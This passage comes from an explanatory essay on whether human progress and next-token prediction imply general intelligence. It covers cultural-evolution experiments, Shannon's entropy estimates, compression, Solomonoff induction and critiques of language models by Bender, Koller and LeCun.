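Here m is the mass of each part and r is its distance from the axle. Moving a weight twice as far out makes its contribution four times as large, so wheels with their weights near the axle spin up more easily. Speed also depends on the centre of mass, because the wheel gets moving sooner if this starts high and off to the correct side. The best design is a compromise, because moving the centre of mass off the axle means leaving some weight farther out.

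The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone except the first in a chain saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned more if they did well and if the next person did well. Afterwards they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Five pairs tested their understanding of inertia and the other five their understanding of the centre of mass.

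On their last attempt, the first students in the chains built wheels that averaged 123.6 metres an hour, and the fifth students built wheels that averaged 145.7. At those speeds, the first students' wheels would take about 29 seconds to cover the track and the fifth students' about 25, while the fastest possible wheel would take about 23. The chains achieved most of the possible gain in speed, but the fifth students understood the wheels no better than the first, averaging 4.47 out of 10 on the test compared with 4.60.

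Students in another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory, but doing so made little difference to the wheels' speeds. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass, 32 received one that covered just one of these, and 18 received something irrelevant. Students whose theory covered one factor understood that factor better but the other one worse. They had mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory, so they learned little about the factor it left out.

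Even so, the students tended to put the centre of mass either at the axle or in the upper right of the wheel, where it helps, rather than choosing arrangements at random. Osiurak and Reynaud see this as technical reasoning, since a person with mistaken ideas about physics can still make sensible guesses. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd replied that they had claimed only that a technology can improve without its makers understanding it better, not that reasoning played no part. They also pointed out that people in a laboratory can study a simple object undisturbed, while someone alone in the Arctic wouldn't have the time or energy to work out how to make kayaks, harpoons and warm clothing.

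The test was also flawed because students could answer that there was "no difference" between two wheels, which was always wrong. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by a member of a team in Lyon, explains that students who expected all three answers to be right equally often could have got about a third of the questions wrong for this reason alone. The team built its own copy of the wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, found that understanding now rose along with speed. A follow-up experiment, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, got a similar result even when participants received only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels.

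Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran a third version of the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people. Scores on the original kind of test were unrelated to wheel speed. The researchers think the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels but then had to compare pictures of them. Participants' written theories did become more accurate over the first four generations, and better theories went with faster wheels. Theories got worse in the fifth generation, perhaps because the writers knew nobody would read them.

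After these replications, it is hard to maintain that understanding did not improve. It is still unclear whether understanding made the wheels faster, because someone who inherits a fast wheel can also learn from it. Högberg and colleagues also note that an experiment can't test invention if it leaves no room for it, and in this one all 20,736 possible wheels were available before the first student started.

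In interviews, skilled bow-makers among the Hadza, who hunt for a living in Tanzania, understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in a bow but not others. Older bow-makers did not clearly know more than younger ones. An ancient tool may therefore not show how much its maker understood. According to The Past's *Technological evolution*, Högberg described the use of arrow poison in southern Africa as requiring "an understanding of cause and effect". The hunters must have noticed that the poison worked, but they could have used it without knowing how it worked.

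### When do explanations help?

Copying a procedure works well as long as conditions stay the same. *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025) reports an experiment on what happens when they change. In 12 groups, over six generations, 1,093 people played an online fishing game. Players chose a bait, saw what they caught and left advice for the next generation, and advice from successful players was more likely to reach someone. In half the groups, each bait kept catching the same fish. In the other half, the researchers switched the baits' effects between generations without telling the players.

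By the last generation, 95.5 per cent of messages in the stable groups mentioned a bait and only 23.6 per cent mentioned a fish. In the changing groups, 78.7 per cent mentioned a fish, so the next player knew what to aim for. Most of the changing groups' messages also mentioned a bait, often to explain which fish it caught, but this information was out of date by the time anyone read it. Only the stable groups got better at the game over the generations, which suggests that explanations do not help when the causes they describe have changed.

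Knowing why a technique works can show people how to extend it, if the causes stay the same. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives an imaginary example. People believe that hawk feathers make the best arrows because hawks fly fast. Then someone realizes that the feathers work because of their twisted shape, and that twisted turkey feathers, which are easier to get, would work even better.

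The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, applies this idea to whole economies. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes knowing *that* something is true of nature from knowing *how* to do something. A technique's "epistemic base" is his term for what people know about why it works. If the base is narrow, people can use the technique, but they have trouble adapting it or telling which improvements are worth trying, and progress gradually stops. In 1810, for instance, Nicolas Appert published a way of preserving food in sealed, heated containers, half a century before Louis Pasteur's work on microbes explained it. Canners didn't have a scientific basis for choosing heating times until the 1890s. Mokyr argues that earlier bursts of growth stalled for lack of such knowledge, and that growth continued after about 1800 because people who studied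 nature and people who made things began to learn from each other.

Other historians explain the Industrial Revolution differently. Robert Allen stresses Britain's high wages and cheap coal, which made labour-saving machines worth paying for, and some of the early ones, such as the spinning jenny, needed no new science. Mokyr's claim is also hard to test for early inventions. The epistemic base can include a craftsman's informal beliefs, even false ones, so a historian can nearly always find something that counts. The claim is more convincing for semiconductors, since people would probably not have purified silicon to one part in billions without a reason to think purity mattered.

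In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argues that every technology combines earlier ones to make use of some natural effect. Each new technology can become a part of others, so the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of parts. For example, 10 parts make 45 possible pairs, and 100 parts make 4,950.

Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tested this idea in a computer simulation in 2006. The program began with one simple logic gate and a list of useful circuit functions. It wired parts together at random and kept any circuit that performed a listed function for the first time or with fewer parts than before. Each circuit it kept could then be used as a part in later ones. After about 250,000 steps, the program had produced some complicated circuits, including, in some runs, one that added two eight-bit numbers. There are about 10^177,554 possible functions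 for a circuit with 16 inputs and nine outputs, so a single random attempt would have had almost no chance of finding that one. When the researchers took the simpler functions off the list, the program no longer reached the complicated ones.

Arthur and Polak's program built an adder from scratch without understanding anything, but they had given it a list of goals and an exact test for each one. Human inventors usually had to decide for themselves what was worth making, and often had only a rough idea of whether it worked.

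Inventions can mix reasoning, copying and accident. In 1824 Jens Reimer, an Inuit hunter in West Greenland, wanted to shoot from a kayak, but it veered off course whenever he stopped paddling to aim. Trailing a line behind it didn't help. Reimer then fixed a wooden plate to the stern, partly under water, imitating a ship's rudder, but it was noisy and the fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters made crude copies and, according to Boyd and colleagues, were so embarrassed by them that they hid them below the waterline. The plates worked there, and hunters refined them into a keel over the next 50 years.

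### Individuals and populations

If progress depends on copying, it should also depend on the number of people. Henrich made this argument in 2004 about Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but had stopped doing both by about 3,000 years ago.

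In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few do better through luck or insight, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much the copies vary and N is the number of learners. Skill grows only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). For an easy skill with α/β equal to 5, about 83 learners are enough. For a harder one with a ratio of 9, it takes about 4,550. An isolated population can therefore lose its most difficult skills while keeping the easy ones, without anyone becoming less intelligent.

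The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment, such as the risk of running out of food, than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the evidence linking population size to complex technology is weak, and that people often don't copy the most skilled person. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and seabirds provided more fat for the effort. Much of what historians know about Tasmanian tools comes from colonists who were violently taking the Tasmanians' land, so it is a poor record of what Tasmanians could do.

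Henrich's general idea that population size matters is probably right, although Tasmania is not good evidence for it. Michelle Kline and Boyd found in 2010 that Pacific islands with more people had more kinds of fishing tools. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory studies, reports that cumulative culture is more likely in larger groups and in groups that are only partly connected.

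Whatever happened in Tasmania, an isolated person invents very little. Derex and Boyd note that children have difficulty inventing even simple tools but make them easily once shown how. *Cultural evolution* (2015) points out that no one alive, however clever, could recreate the modern world alone. A fair test of a single model would therefore compare it with a single person who has the same problem, tools and chances to try things out. Even that wouldn't be equal, because the model has absorbed far more text than anyone could read. Experiments that compare children with language models are closer to this test, but they can't show whether a large population of models would make progress over many generations. Finding that out would take something like the sealed world of models that Byrnes imagined.

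All this weakens the sceptic's premise that human progress shows general intelligence in individuals. Populations solved problems that none of their members could have solved alone, sometimes without anyone understanding the solution. Complex artefacts also don't prove that their makers were clever. According to Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, human artefacts were until recently not obviously more complex than those of animals that lack culture and have limited intelligence. Osiurak and Reynaud give individual reasoning a central role, but the ability they describe is specific to physical objects and distinct from the reasoning that abstract puzzles test.

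The sceptic can still argue more narrowly that people guess better than chance, notice what happens and, especially in recent centuries, have found explanations that helped others decide where to look next. People could also correct their mistakes by observing the results, as when a hunter saw a kayak veer or a student timed a wheel. A base model has never tried anything and seen it fail, although many of the people whose writing it learned from had.

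## Why might predicting text well require more than copying it?

Many people who tried things recorded the results, and a model might predict their writing better if it could work out some of what they knew. This is the main theoretical reason to think that prediction could lead to problem solving. Part of the argument is mathematics that holds for any predictor, and part depends on what real networks learn.

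### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, measured how predictable English is. He asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter. After each wrong guess, he gave the right letter and the person went on to the next. In one passage, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. Most of the mistakes came at the beginning of a word or syllable, where more continuations were possible.

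In a second version, the player kept guessing until the letter was right. Shannon used the number of guesses to estimate the entropy of English, which is the best possible predictor's average loss in bits per letter. Someone who knew nothing about English would lose about 4.75 bits per symbol when choosing among 27 symbols. Knowing how common each letter is reduces this to 4.03, and knowing the common pairs reduces it to 3.32. When players could see the previous 100 letters, Shannon put the figure between 0.6 and 1.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from what they knew about words, grammar and the subject of the passage.

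Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, repeated the game with four language models. With 100 characters of context, the models' losses were within Shannon's range. The losses kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or several pages, except on poetry, where they levelled off. The models were evidently using information from pages earlier, although some of it could have been as simple as the topic or a recurring name.

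### What a lower loss means

Call the true probabilities of different texts p and the model's probabilities q. The expected loss then has two parts:

expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the lowest average loss any predictor can reach. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits the model loses because its probabilities differ from the true ones. The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. The overconfident model in the earlier "stone" example lost 3.3 bits on average, of which 1 was entropy and 2.3 were divergence.

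Training can't change the entropy, so it can lower the expected loss on new text only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to the true ones. The true probabilities depend on whatever produced the text, including the rules of grammar, the writer's intentions and how an experiment turned out. If one of these affects the words and the model doesn't account for it, some divergence remains. A model can also lower its loss on the training text by memorizing it, but that may not help it predict other text.

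### Prediction as compression

Shannon noticed that when a person guesses a passage letter by letter, every correctly guessed letter can be replaced with a dash without losing information. The person's identical twin, who would make the same guesses, could restore the passage from the dashes and the few remaining letters. A good predictor can therefore be used to compress files.

Arithmetic coding does this with a language model. The program divides the line from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible next token, and makes each slice as wide as the token's probability. With the probabilities given earlier for "She struck the flint with a", "stone" could take the slice from 0 to 0.5 and "hammer" the slice from 0.5 to 0.75. The program picks the slice for the actual next token, divides that slice for the following token, and continues to the end of the text. It then stores a number that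 identifies the final slice. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01 leave a slice 0.00125 wide, which takes at most 11 bits to identify, compared with a loss of 9.64 bits on those tokens. The difference is negligible on a long text, so training a model to lower its loss is the same as training it to compress.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, compared language models with ordinary compression programs, including gzip. Gzip mostly works by replacing a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy, so its results give a rough idea of how far literal copying can go. Gzip reduced Wikipedia text, split into 2,048-byte pieces, to 48.1 per cent of its size, while Meta's Llama 2 reduced it to 8.9 per cent.

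Llama 2 had probably seen much of Wikipedia in training, but memory is a less likely explanation for the results on images and sound. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model that had learned mainly from text, compressed pieces of greyscale photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the photographs to 58.5 per cent, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3 per cent.

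These figures leave out the size of the model. Llama 2's weights take up about 14 gigabytes and each test file was one gigabyte, so sending the model along with the file would take more than 14 times as much data as the original file. But the weights are much smaller than the training text, which was about two trillion tokens, or several terabytes, so they can store only a small fraction of it word for word.

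### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how well a predictor could do if computing power were unlimited. His predictor runs every possible prediction program at once and averages their answers, giving shorter programs more weight:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x)

Here x is the text so far, q is one of the programs, q(x) is the probability it gives to the text, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Since the sum includes every program, S(x) can't be smaller than any single term. Taking logarithms gives

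loss of S ≤ loss of q + ℓ(q)

for every q. Suppose the best program for predicting a library is a billion bits long. Over the whole library, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most a billion bits more than that program does, although it starts out knowing nothing about the library. If the library has a trillion tokens, that is a thousandth of a bit per token.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable process generates the text, the total expected squared error of his predictor's probabilities stays below a fixed limit, however long the text runs. The limit depends on the length of the shortest program for the process. When the process involves no chance, the number of wrong predictions also has a limit that depends on this length, according to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. A predictor that makes only finitely many mistakes on an endless sequence must eventually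 follow the rule behind it.

No computer can run this predictor. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) adds that any predictor with the same guarantee would also have to be uncomputable. Solomonoff's bound doesn't apply to a real network, which has a fixed number of weights, does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token and learns by small adjustments. His result still makes it reasonable to expect better prediction to involve finding more of the rules, but it can't be used to estimate how many a particular network will find.

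### The detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known illustration in a conversation transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). On the last page of a detective novel, the detective gathers everyone to name the murderer, and the model has to predict the name. Sutskever argued that predicting it better requires understanding more of the story. He described text as a "projection of the world", and thought that a network which compresses text well enough ends up representing the people and events behind it. His other example was that models which had never processed an image could still tell that red is closer to orange than to blue, because people's writing contains traces of what they see.

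A model could also get the murderer's name right by using a review of the book, or the pattern that the murderer is seldom the first suspect. The example is convincing only if the novel is new and gives enough clues to identify the murderer, and if the model does better than such patterns would allow.

In *Ilya Sutskever*, another interview from that year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that a system which learns to predict people could match them but not surpass them. Sutskever replied that you could ask it what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if no such person exists. If the model has learned how ordinary people's thoughts and characters lead to their actions, it may be able to work out how a more able person would behave. He expected this to work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

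Pretraining corrects a model only against text that somebody wrote. A model can learn how a strong chess player's comments differ from a weak one's, and perhaps extend the trend a little beyond the best player, but there is no text from a stronger player to check the result against. Sutskever later became less optimistic about scale. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that making models another hundred times larger would help but would not transform what they can do.

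### Why predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the idea that a model can't become more intelligent than the people whose text it learns from. He pointed out that predicting a text can take more ability than producing it.

One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length jumble of characters. Computing the hash is easy, but working back from the hash to the input is extremely hard. A web page might print a hash followed by the input it came from. The page's author chose the input, ran a program to get the hash and pasted the hash first. A reader predicting the input from the hash must undo the function. If the input is eight random lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities. A predictor that can't undo the hash has a loss of nearly 38 bits on those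 letters, compared with almost zero for one that can.

Ordinary documents can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing a results section only have to report what their instruments recorded, whereas a model has to predict it from the description of the experiment. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of medical case histories. The doctor watches the patient and writes down what happens, but a model would need something like a theory of the disease to predict the next entry reliably.

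In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on problems small enough to analyse completely. They took a row of 32 random zeros and ones and applied a simple fixed rule to it four times. They showed a language model the original row with some digits missing and trained it to predict the final row. Generating the data only required applying the rule forwards, but to predict it well, the model had to infer the missing digits from the first part of the final row. It learned to do this about as well as possible, but the computing power it needed grew exponentially with the number of missing digits, as if it were trying every combination and ruling out those that didn't fit.

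In an easier version, a program produced sequences of eight symbols from a table giving the chance that each symbol follows each other symbol. The model was given the table with some entries removed, followed by the sequence. Its final loss matched that of an ideal predictor that uses the entries it has and estimates the missing ones from the sequence so far. The program didn't need to estimate any entries, so the model had learned a method that was not part of the process it was predicting.

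Readers objected to Yudkowsky's examples in the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One wrote that you can infer very little about what a system will do from what would lower its loss. People would love to predict lottery numbers, but that doesn't make them any better at it. Another saw no reason to think that real networks could ever predict well enough for the hard cases to matter. Yudkowsky answered that he was only rebutting the claim that training on human text can't produce abilities beyond those of its writers. He is right that the writers' abilities don't set an upper limit, though a model may still fall well short of them.

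### A theorem about longer passages

In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, a model that predicts single tokens well also writes passages that make sense as a whole. They imagine a checker, a small program that reads the beginning of a document and the next k tokens, then guesses whether those tokens came from the training distribution or from the model. The checker's advantage is how much more often it flags the model's text than real text. The theorem states that if you minimize the next-token loss at suitable network sizes, then with probability at least 0.9 you need to try only two sizes to get a model against which no checker up to a chosen size has an advantage greater than ε.

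The proof turns any successful checker into a better model. Suppose a model gets sums wrong more often than its training text does, and a small program can spot the wrong ones. A slightly larger model could contain that program and make the passages it flags less probable. If the checker's advantage is α, this lowers the loss by at least α²/4k per token. So if moving to the slightly larger size hardly lowers the best achievable loss, no checker with a substantial advantage can exist, and we can conclude this without searching for one or knowing what it would look for.

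The theorem has demanding conditions:

- It covers recurrent neural networks, which read a text in order and carry a memory forward. Most current language models are transformers, which work differently.
- It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of the given size. Real training offers no such guarantee.
- It concerns the expected loss over all the text that could occur, and Cao and Vempala leave open how much text a model would need to learn from.
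- The network may need a running time that grows exponentially with k.

The bound on the network's size is also very large. For passages of 100 tokens and an advantage of at most 0.1, it is about 100 million times the combined size of the checker and the passage, before a constant factor. The relevant difference in loss is only about 0.00004 bits per token.

The allowance for running time is probably unavoidable. Some text might give a large number followed by its prime factors. A small program can check the factors by multiplying them, so a model that satisfied the theorem would have to find them, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. The theorem also guarantees only a match with the training text. If the people who wrote that text often made arithmetic mistakes, a model that matched it perfectly would make them just as often.

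### Does the training task describe the mind?

In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper explained that current assistants have had much more training than a pure text predictor. Readers objected that the extra training was only a layer on top of a machine that still predicts tokens. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, responded to that objection.

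Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argued that describing an AI as just a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped a mind with what the mind does. Evolution shaped human brains by favouring whatever helped people survive and have children, but someone doing a maths problem is thinking about the maths, not about having children. Similarly, training on prediction shaped a model's weights, but the model's calculations needn't consist of looking up which token usually follows which.

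Alexander thinks the way brains learn is a closer parallel, and calls it a "very close (not exact)" counterpart of next-token prediction. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. A child may learn addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Alexander concludes that if next-token prediction makes AI a mere predictor, then predictive coding makes us mere predictors too.

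The parallel is looser than he suggests. Predictive coding is an influential theory, but neuroscientists still dispute how much of the brain's learning it explains. People also learn from pain, hunger and success, and they can choose what to observe next. A child who wonders whether a cup will break can drop it, while a model in pretraining gets the same documents whatever it predicts. Models also learn from trillions of words, while Sutskever estimated that a person hears about a billion in a lifetime.

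Alexander's main point doesn't depend on the brain working this way. We can't tell whether a model reasons from its training task alone, just as we can't tell whether an animal reasons from the fact that natural selection shaped it. Yet natural selection also shaped bacteria and moss, which don't do maths. His argument removes a reason to deny that models think, but doesn't give us a reason to believe they do.

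### Other routes to a low loss

A perfect predictor would have to take account of everything that affects the text. Real models are imperfect, and learning to predict the hardest parts reduces their loss only slightly. Suppose a model's loss averages three bits per token on a detective novel of 100,000 tokens, or 300,000 bits in all. If there are eight equally likely suspects, working out who did it saves three bits on the name, one part in 100,000 of the total. The model could save far more by predicting punctuation slightly better. Over trillions of tokens, small savings like this may add up, but a network of limited size will tend to learn easier patterns first.

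A model may also find an approximation that works nearly as well as the real cause. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict how a row of cells would look after many applications of another simple rule. A model can do this by applying the rule repeatedly, or by learning how recurring patterns in the row move and what happens when they collide. Models that had to give the final row immediately seemed to learn more of these patterns as they got more computing power. Models that could write out the steps in between did worse at first, then improved abruptly once they had enough computing power, probably because they had learned the rule itself. Learning the patterns still takes more than copying, and a biologist does something similar when studying animals without calculating the motion of their atoms. But a prediction based on patterns can fail when an unfamiliar one appears.

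For the same reason, a model's loss is an unreliable guide to how much it has learned that it can use on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. The second format is harder to predict because the model has to infer how the game reached that position, so the training loss was higher. After some further training, both models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the model with the higher loss was clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

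## Does training on prediction limit what a model can do?

Some critics think training on text leaves gaps that lowering the loss cannot close. Others accept text as a starting point but think predicting it one token at a time is a bad way to learn, or to write anything long. These objections need separate answers, partly because several apply only to base models.

### The octopus and the parrot

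In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and messaging each other through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how to improve it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it replies with praise, as B used to when A wrote in similar words. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks. A asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus has nothing useful to suggest.

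Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between linguistic form, such as marks on a page, and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is about something outside language. They conclude that the octopus can't learn meaning, however many messages it intercepts, because it has only form to learn from. They likewise argue that a model trained on Java programs without their inputs and outputs would have no way to learn what the programs do. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Bender wrote with three colleagues, gave this view its slogan. It describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning.

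*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that the "stochastic parrot" slogan has been refuted on some readings but remains valid on others, because nobody defined it clearly. If understanding means recovering a speaker's intention, a base model might lack it no matter what it could do. But Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sensitive enough test, and the specific failures they expected haven't lasted. In the paper's discussion, one reader pointed out that Bender and Koller had said completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3, a base model released the same year as their prediction, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly after a few examples. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help fending off a bear with sticks, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants give practical advice, although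 post-training contributed to that.

The octopus had only two people's messages, while a language model trains on text by millions of people writing about how heavy coconuts are, how ropes fray and why catapults miss. Bender and Koller answer that the amount of text doesn't matter, since people always have new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies. Their answer assumes that the octopus can only memorize. A system that had learned some general rules about ropes wouldn't need a separate reply for every message.

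Philosophers also dispute how much contact with a thing a speaker needs in order to refer to it. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still meant elms, because other people could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have argued that a language model's words may refer in a similar way, through the history of how people have used them. They may be right, but this doesn't help much with the catapult, because a speaker can refer to a thing without being able to identify it, as Putnam could with elms.

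Bender and Koller accept that other kinds of data could supply meaning, such as photographs paired with text, or even unit tests in Java code, which give an input and the expected output. They considered it impossible for a model trained on text and unconnected photographs to answer how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Many current models train on text and images together and can answer such questions. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, also learned from recordings of a robot and produced the movements of its arm as tokens. Told to pick up the extinct animal, it picked up a toy dinosaur. These models still learn by predicting tokens, but by Bender and Koller's own account, their argument doesn't cover them.

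LeCun doubts that next-token prediction will work well for the physical world. The Decoder reports a debate in which he pointed out that a model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list everything that might happen next in a video. He prefers systems that predict an abstract description of the scene and ignore most of the detail. He also said that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data, mostly through the eyes, as a language model gets from 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. The child learned within months that things fall. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, replied that models can solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data.

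Both points can be true, because solving Olympiad problems doesn't require physical skills such as catching a falling plate. LeCun's comparison is also less striking than its numbers make it seem, because much of what a child sees is nearly the same from one moment to the next. People blind from birth reason as well as anyone else, though they can touch and move things. His objection is stronger for robots than for mathematics or programming.

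### Do small errors add up?

LeCun has another objection, which applies to long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the answer somewhere from which it can no longer be correct. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000 attempts. Better training can make e smaller, but the probability of a correct answer still falls towards zero as answers get longer. LeCun concludes that autoregressive models, which use their own earlier output as input, are "doomed". He was still saying so in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

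In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions whether it describes the systems people run. The formula assumes that errors are independent and cannot be corrected. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

A small chance of repair changes the result completely. Suppose that an answer which has gone wrong has a probability r of getting back on course with each further token. Over a long answer, the chance of being on course settles at

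r / (e + r)

With e at 0.01 and r at 0.1, that is 91 per cent, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or a million. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured one value of r that holds for every task.

Checking the work helps even if the model can't repair anything. In the 1,000-token example, a program that checked only finished answers would generate about 23 million tokens, on average, to get a correct one. If it could check every 100 tokens and redo any stretch that contained an error, each stretch would take about 2.7 attempts, and the whole answer would take about 2,700 tokens. Early toolmakers could also check their work partway through, which gave them an advantage over makers of birch tar. LeCun's conclusion is still a reasonable worry about long work that nobody can check until the end, if the model seldom detects its own mistakes.

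### A shortcut in training

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the formula assumes the model has learned to predict each token well. They found a simple task on which ordinary training doesn't produce such a model.

The task is to find a route through a set of numbered points. Several paths lead away from a starting point, and only one of them reaches the goal. The model gets the connections in random order, followed by the start and the goal. For example:

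22→9, 7→12, 31→5, 7→40, 12→31, 40→22; start 7, goal 9

The answer is 7, 40, 22, 9. A person can find it easily by working backwards, since only 22 leads to 9, only 40 leads to 22, and only 7 leads to 40.

During pretraining, a model predicts each token from the real text before it, not from its own earlier guesses. Researchers call this teacher forcing. On the example, it works like this:

1. The model receives the puzzle and the 7, and has to predict 40. Since 12 also follows 7, it can't choose correctly without tracing the route back from the goal.
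2. Whatever it predicted, it now receives the 40 and has to predict 22. It only needs to find the connection that begins with 40.
3. It receives the 22 and finds 9 in the same way.

The model soon learns to predict every token except the first choice by looking up the next connection. After that, it learns nothing more from the later tokens, although they could have helped it learn to work backwards. It has only the first choice left to learn from, and a method that gets even one backward step wrong predicts that choice no better than guessing.

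Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 puzzles each. On all but the hardest ones, the models learned the training examples perfectly and then did about as well as chance on new puzzles of the same shape. If the researchers supplied a first step at random, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. These are the results for GPT-2 Large:

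| Paths | Points per path, with the start | Chance | Ordinary training | Answer written backwards | Earlier answer tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |

Writing the answer backwards makes every token easy to predict. Hiding the earlier answer tokens prevents the model from using them as a shortcut, and on shorter paths this was enough for it to learn to look ahead. The network was therefore capable of the task but had not learned it under the original training.

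With only two paths, a program could avoid this failure by trying both and checking which one reaches the goal, but this is impractical with thousands of possible first steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that stories cause similar trouble, since a novelist has to plan the explanation before writing the mystery, but they didn't test this. They also didn't show the failure in very large models. But in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund found that models can learn the task with teacher forcing when the set-up is different.

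Predicting slightly further ahead also works. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, added extra outputs to a network during training so that it had to predict several tokens at once. After training, it wrote one token at a time. On puzzles with two paths of five points, predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent with half a million examples. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50 per cent however many examples the network had. In a small network that they could analyse fully, the first layer located the goal and the second found the point leading to it, so the network had learned to work backwards.

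They then tried puzzles in which the route branches at every point, so that looking up the next connection isn't enough. Ordinary training now improved with more data, but predicting extra tokens still did better in most settings. It also helped with 3-SAT, a logic problem in which the solver chooses true or false for each variable so that every condition holds. Accuracy rose from 10.4 per cent with ordinary training to 87.5 per cent with seven predicted tokens. Accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic game, rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent.

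Developers already use the method in some large models, including DeepSeek-V3. The method still trains a model only to predict text, so the path-finding failure is evidence of a limit in predicting a single token at a time, not in prediction generally.

### Planning before writing

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used the same kind of puzzle to measure how many steps ahead a model can plan before it writes anything. They trained each model on puzzles of a single length and asked it only for the first point on the route. They credited a model with planning to a given depth if it did clearly better than chance, even if it made many mistakes.

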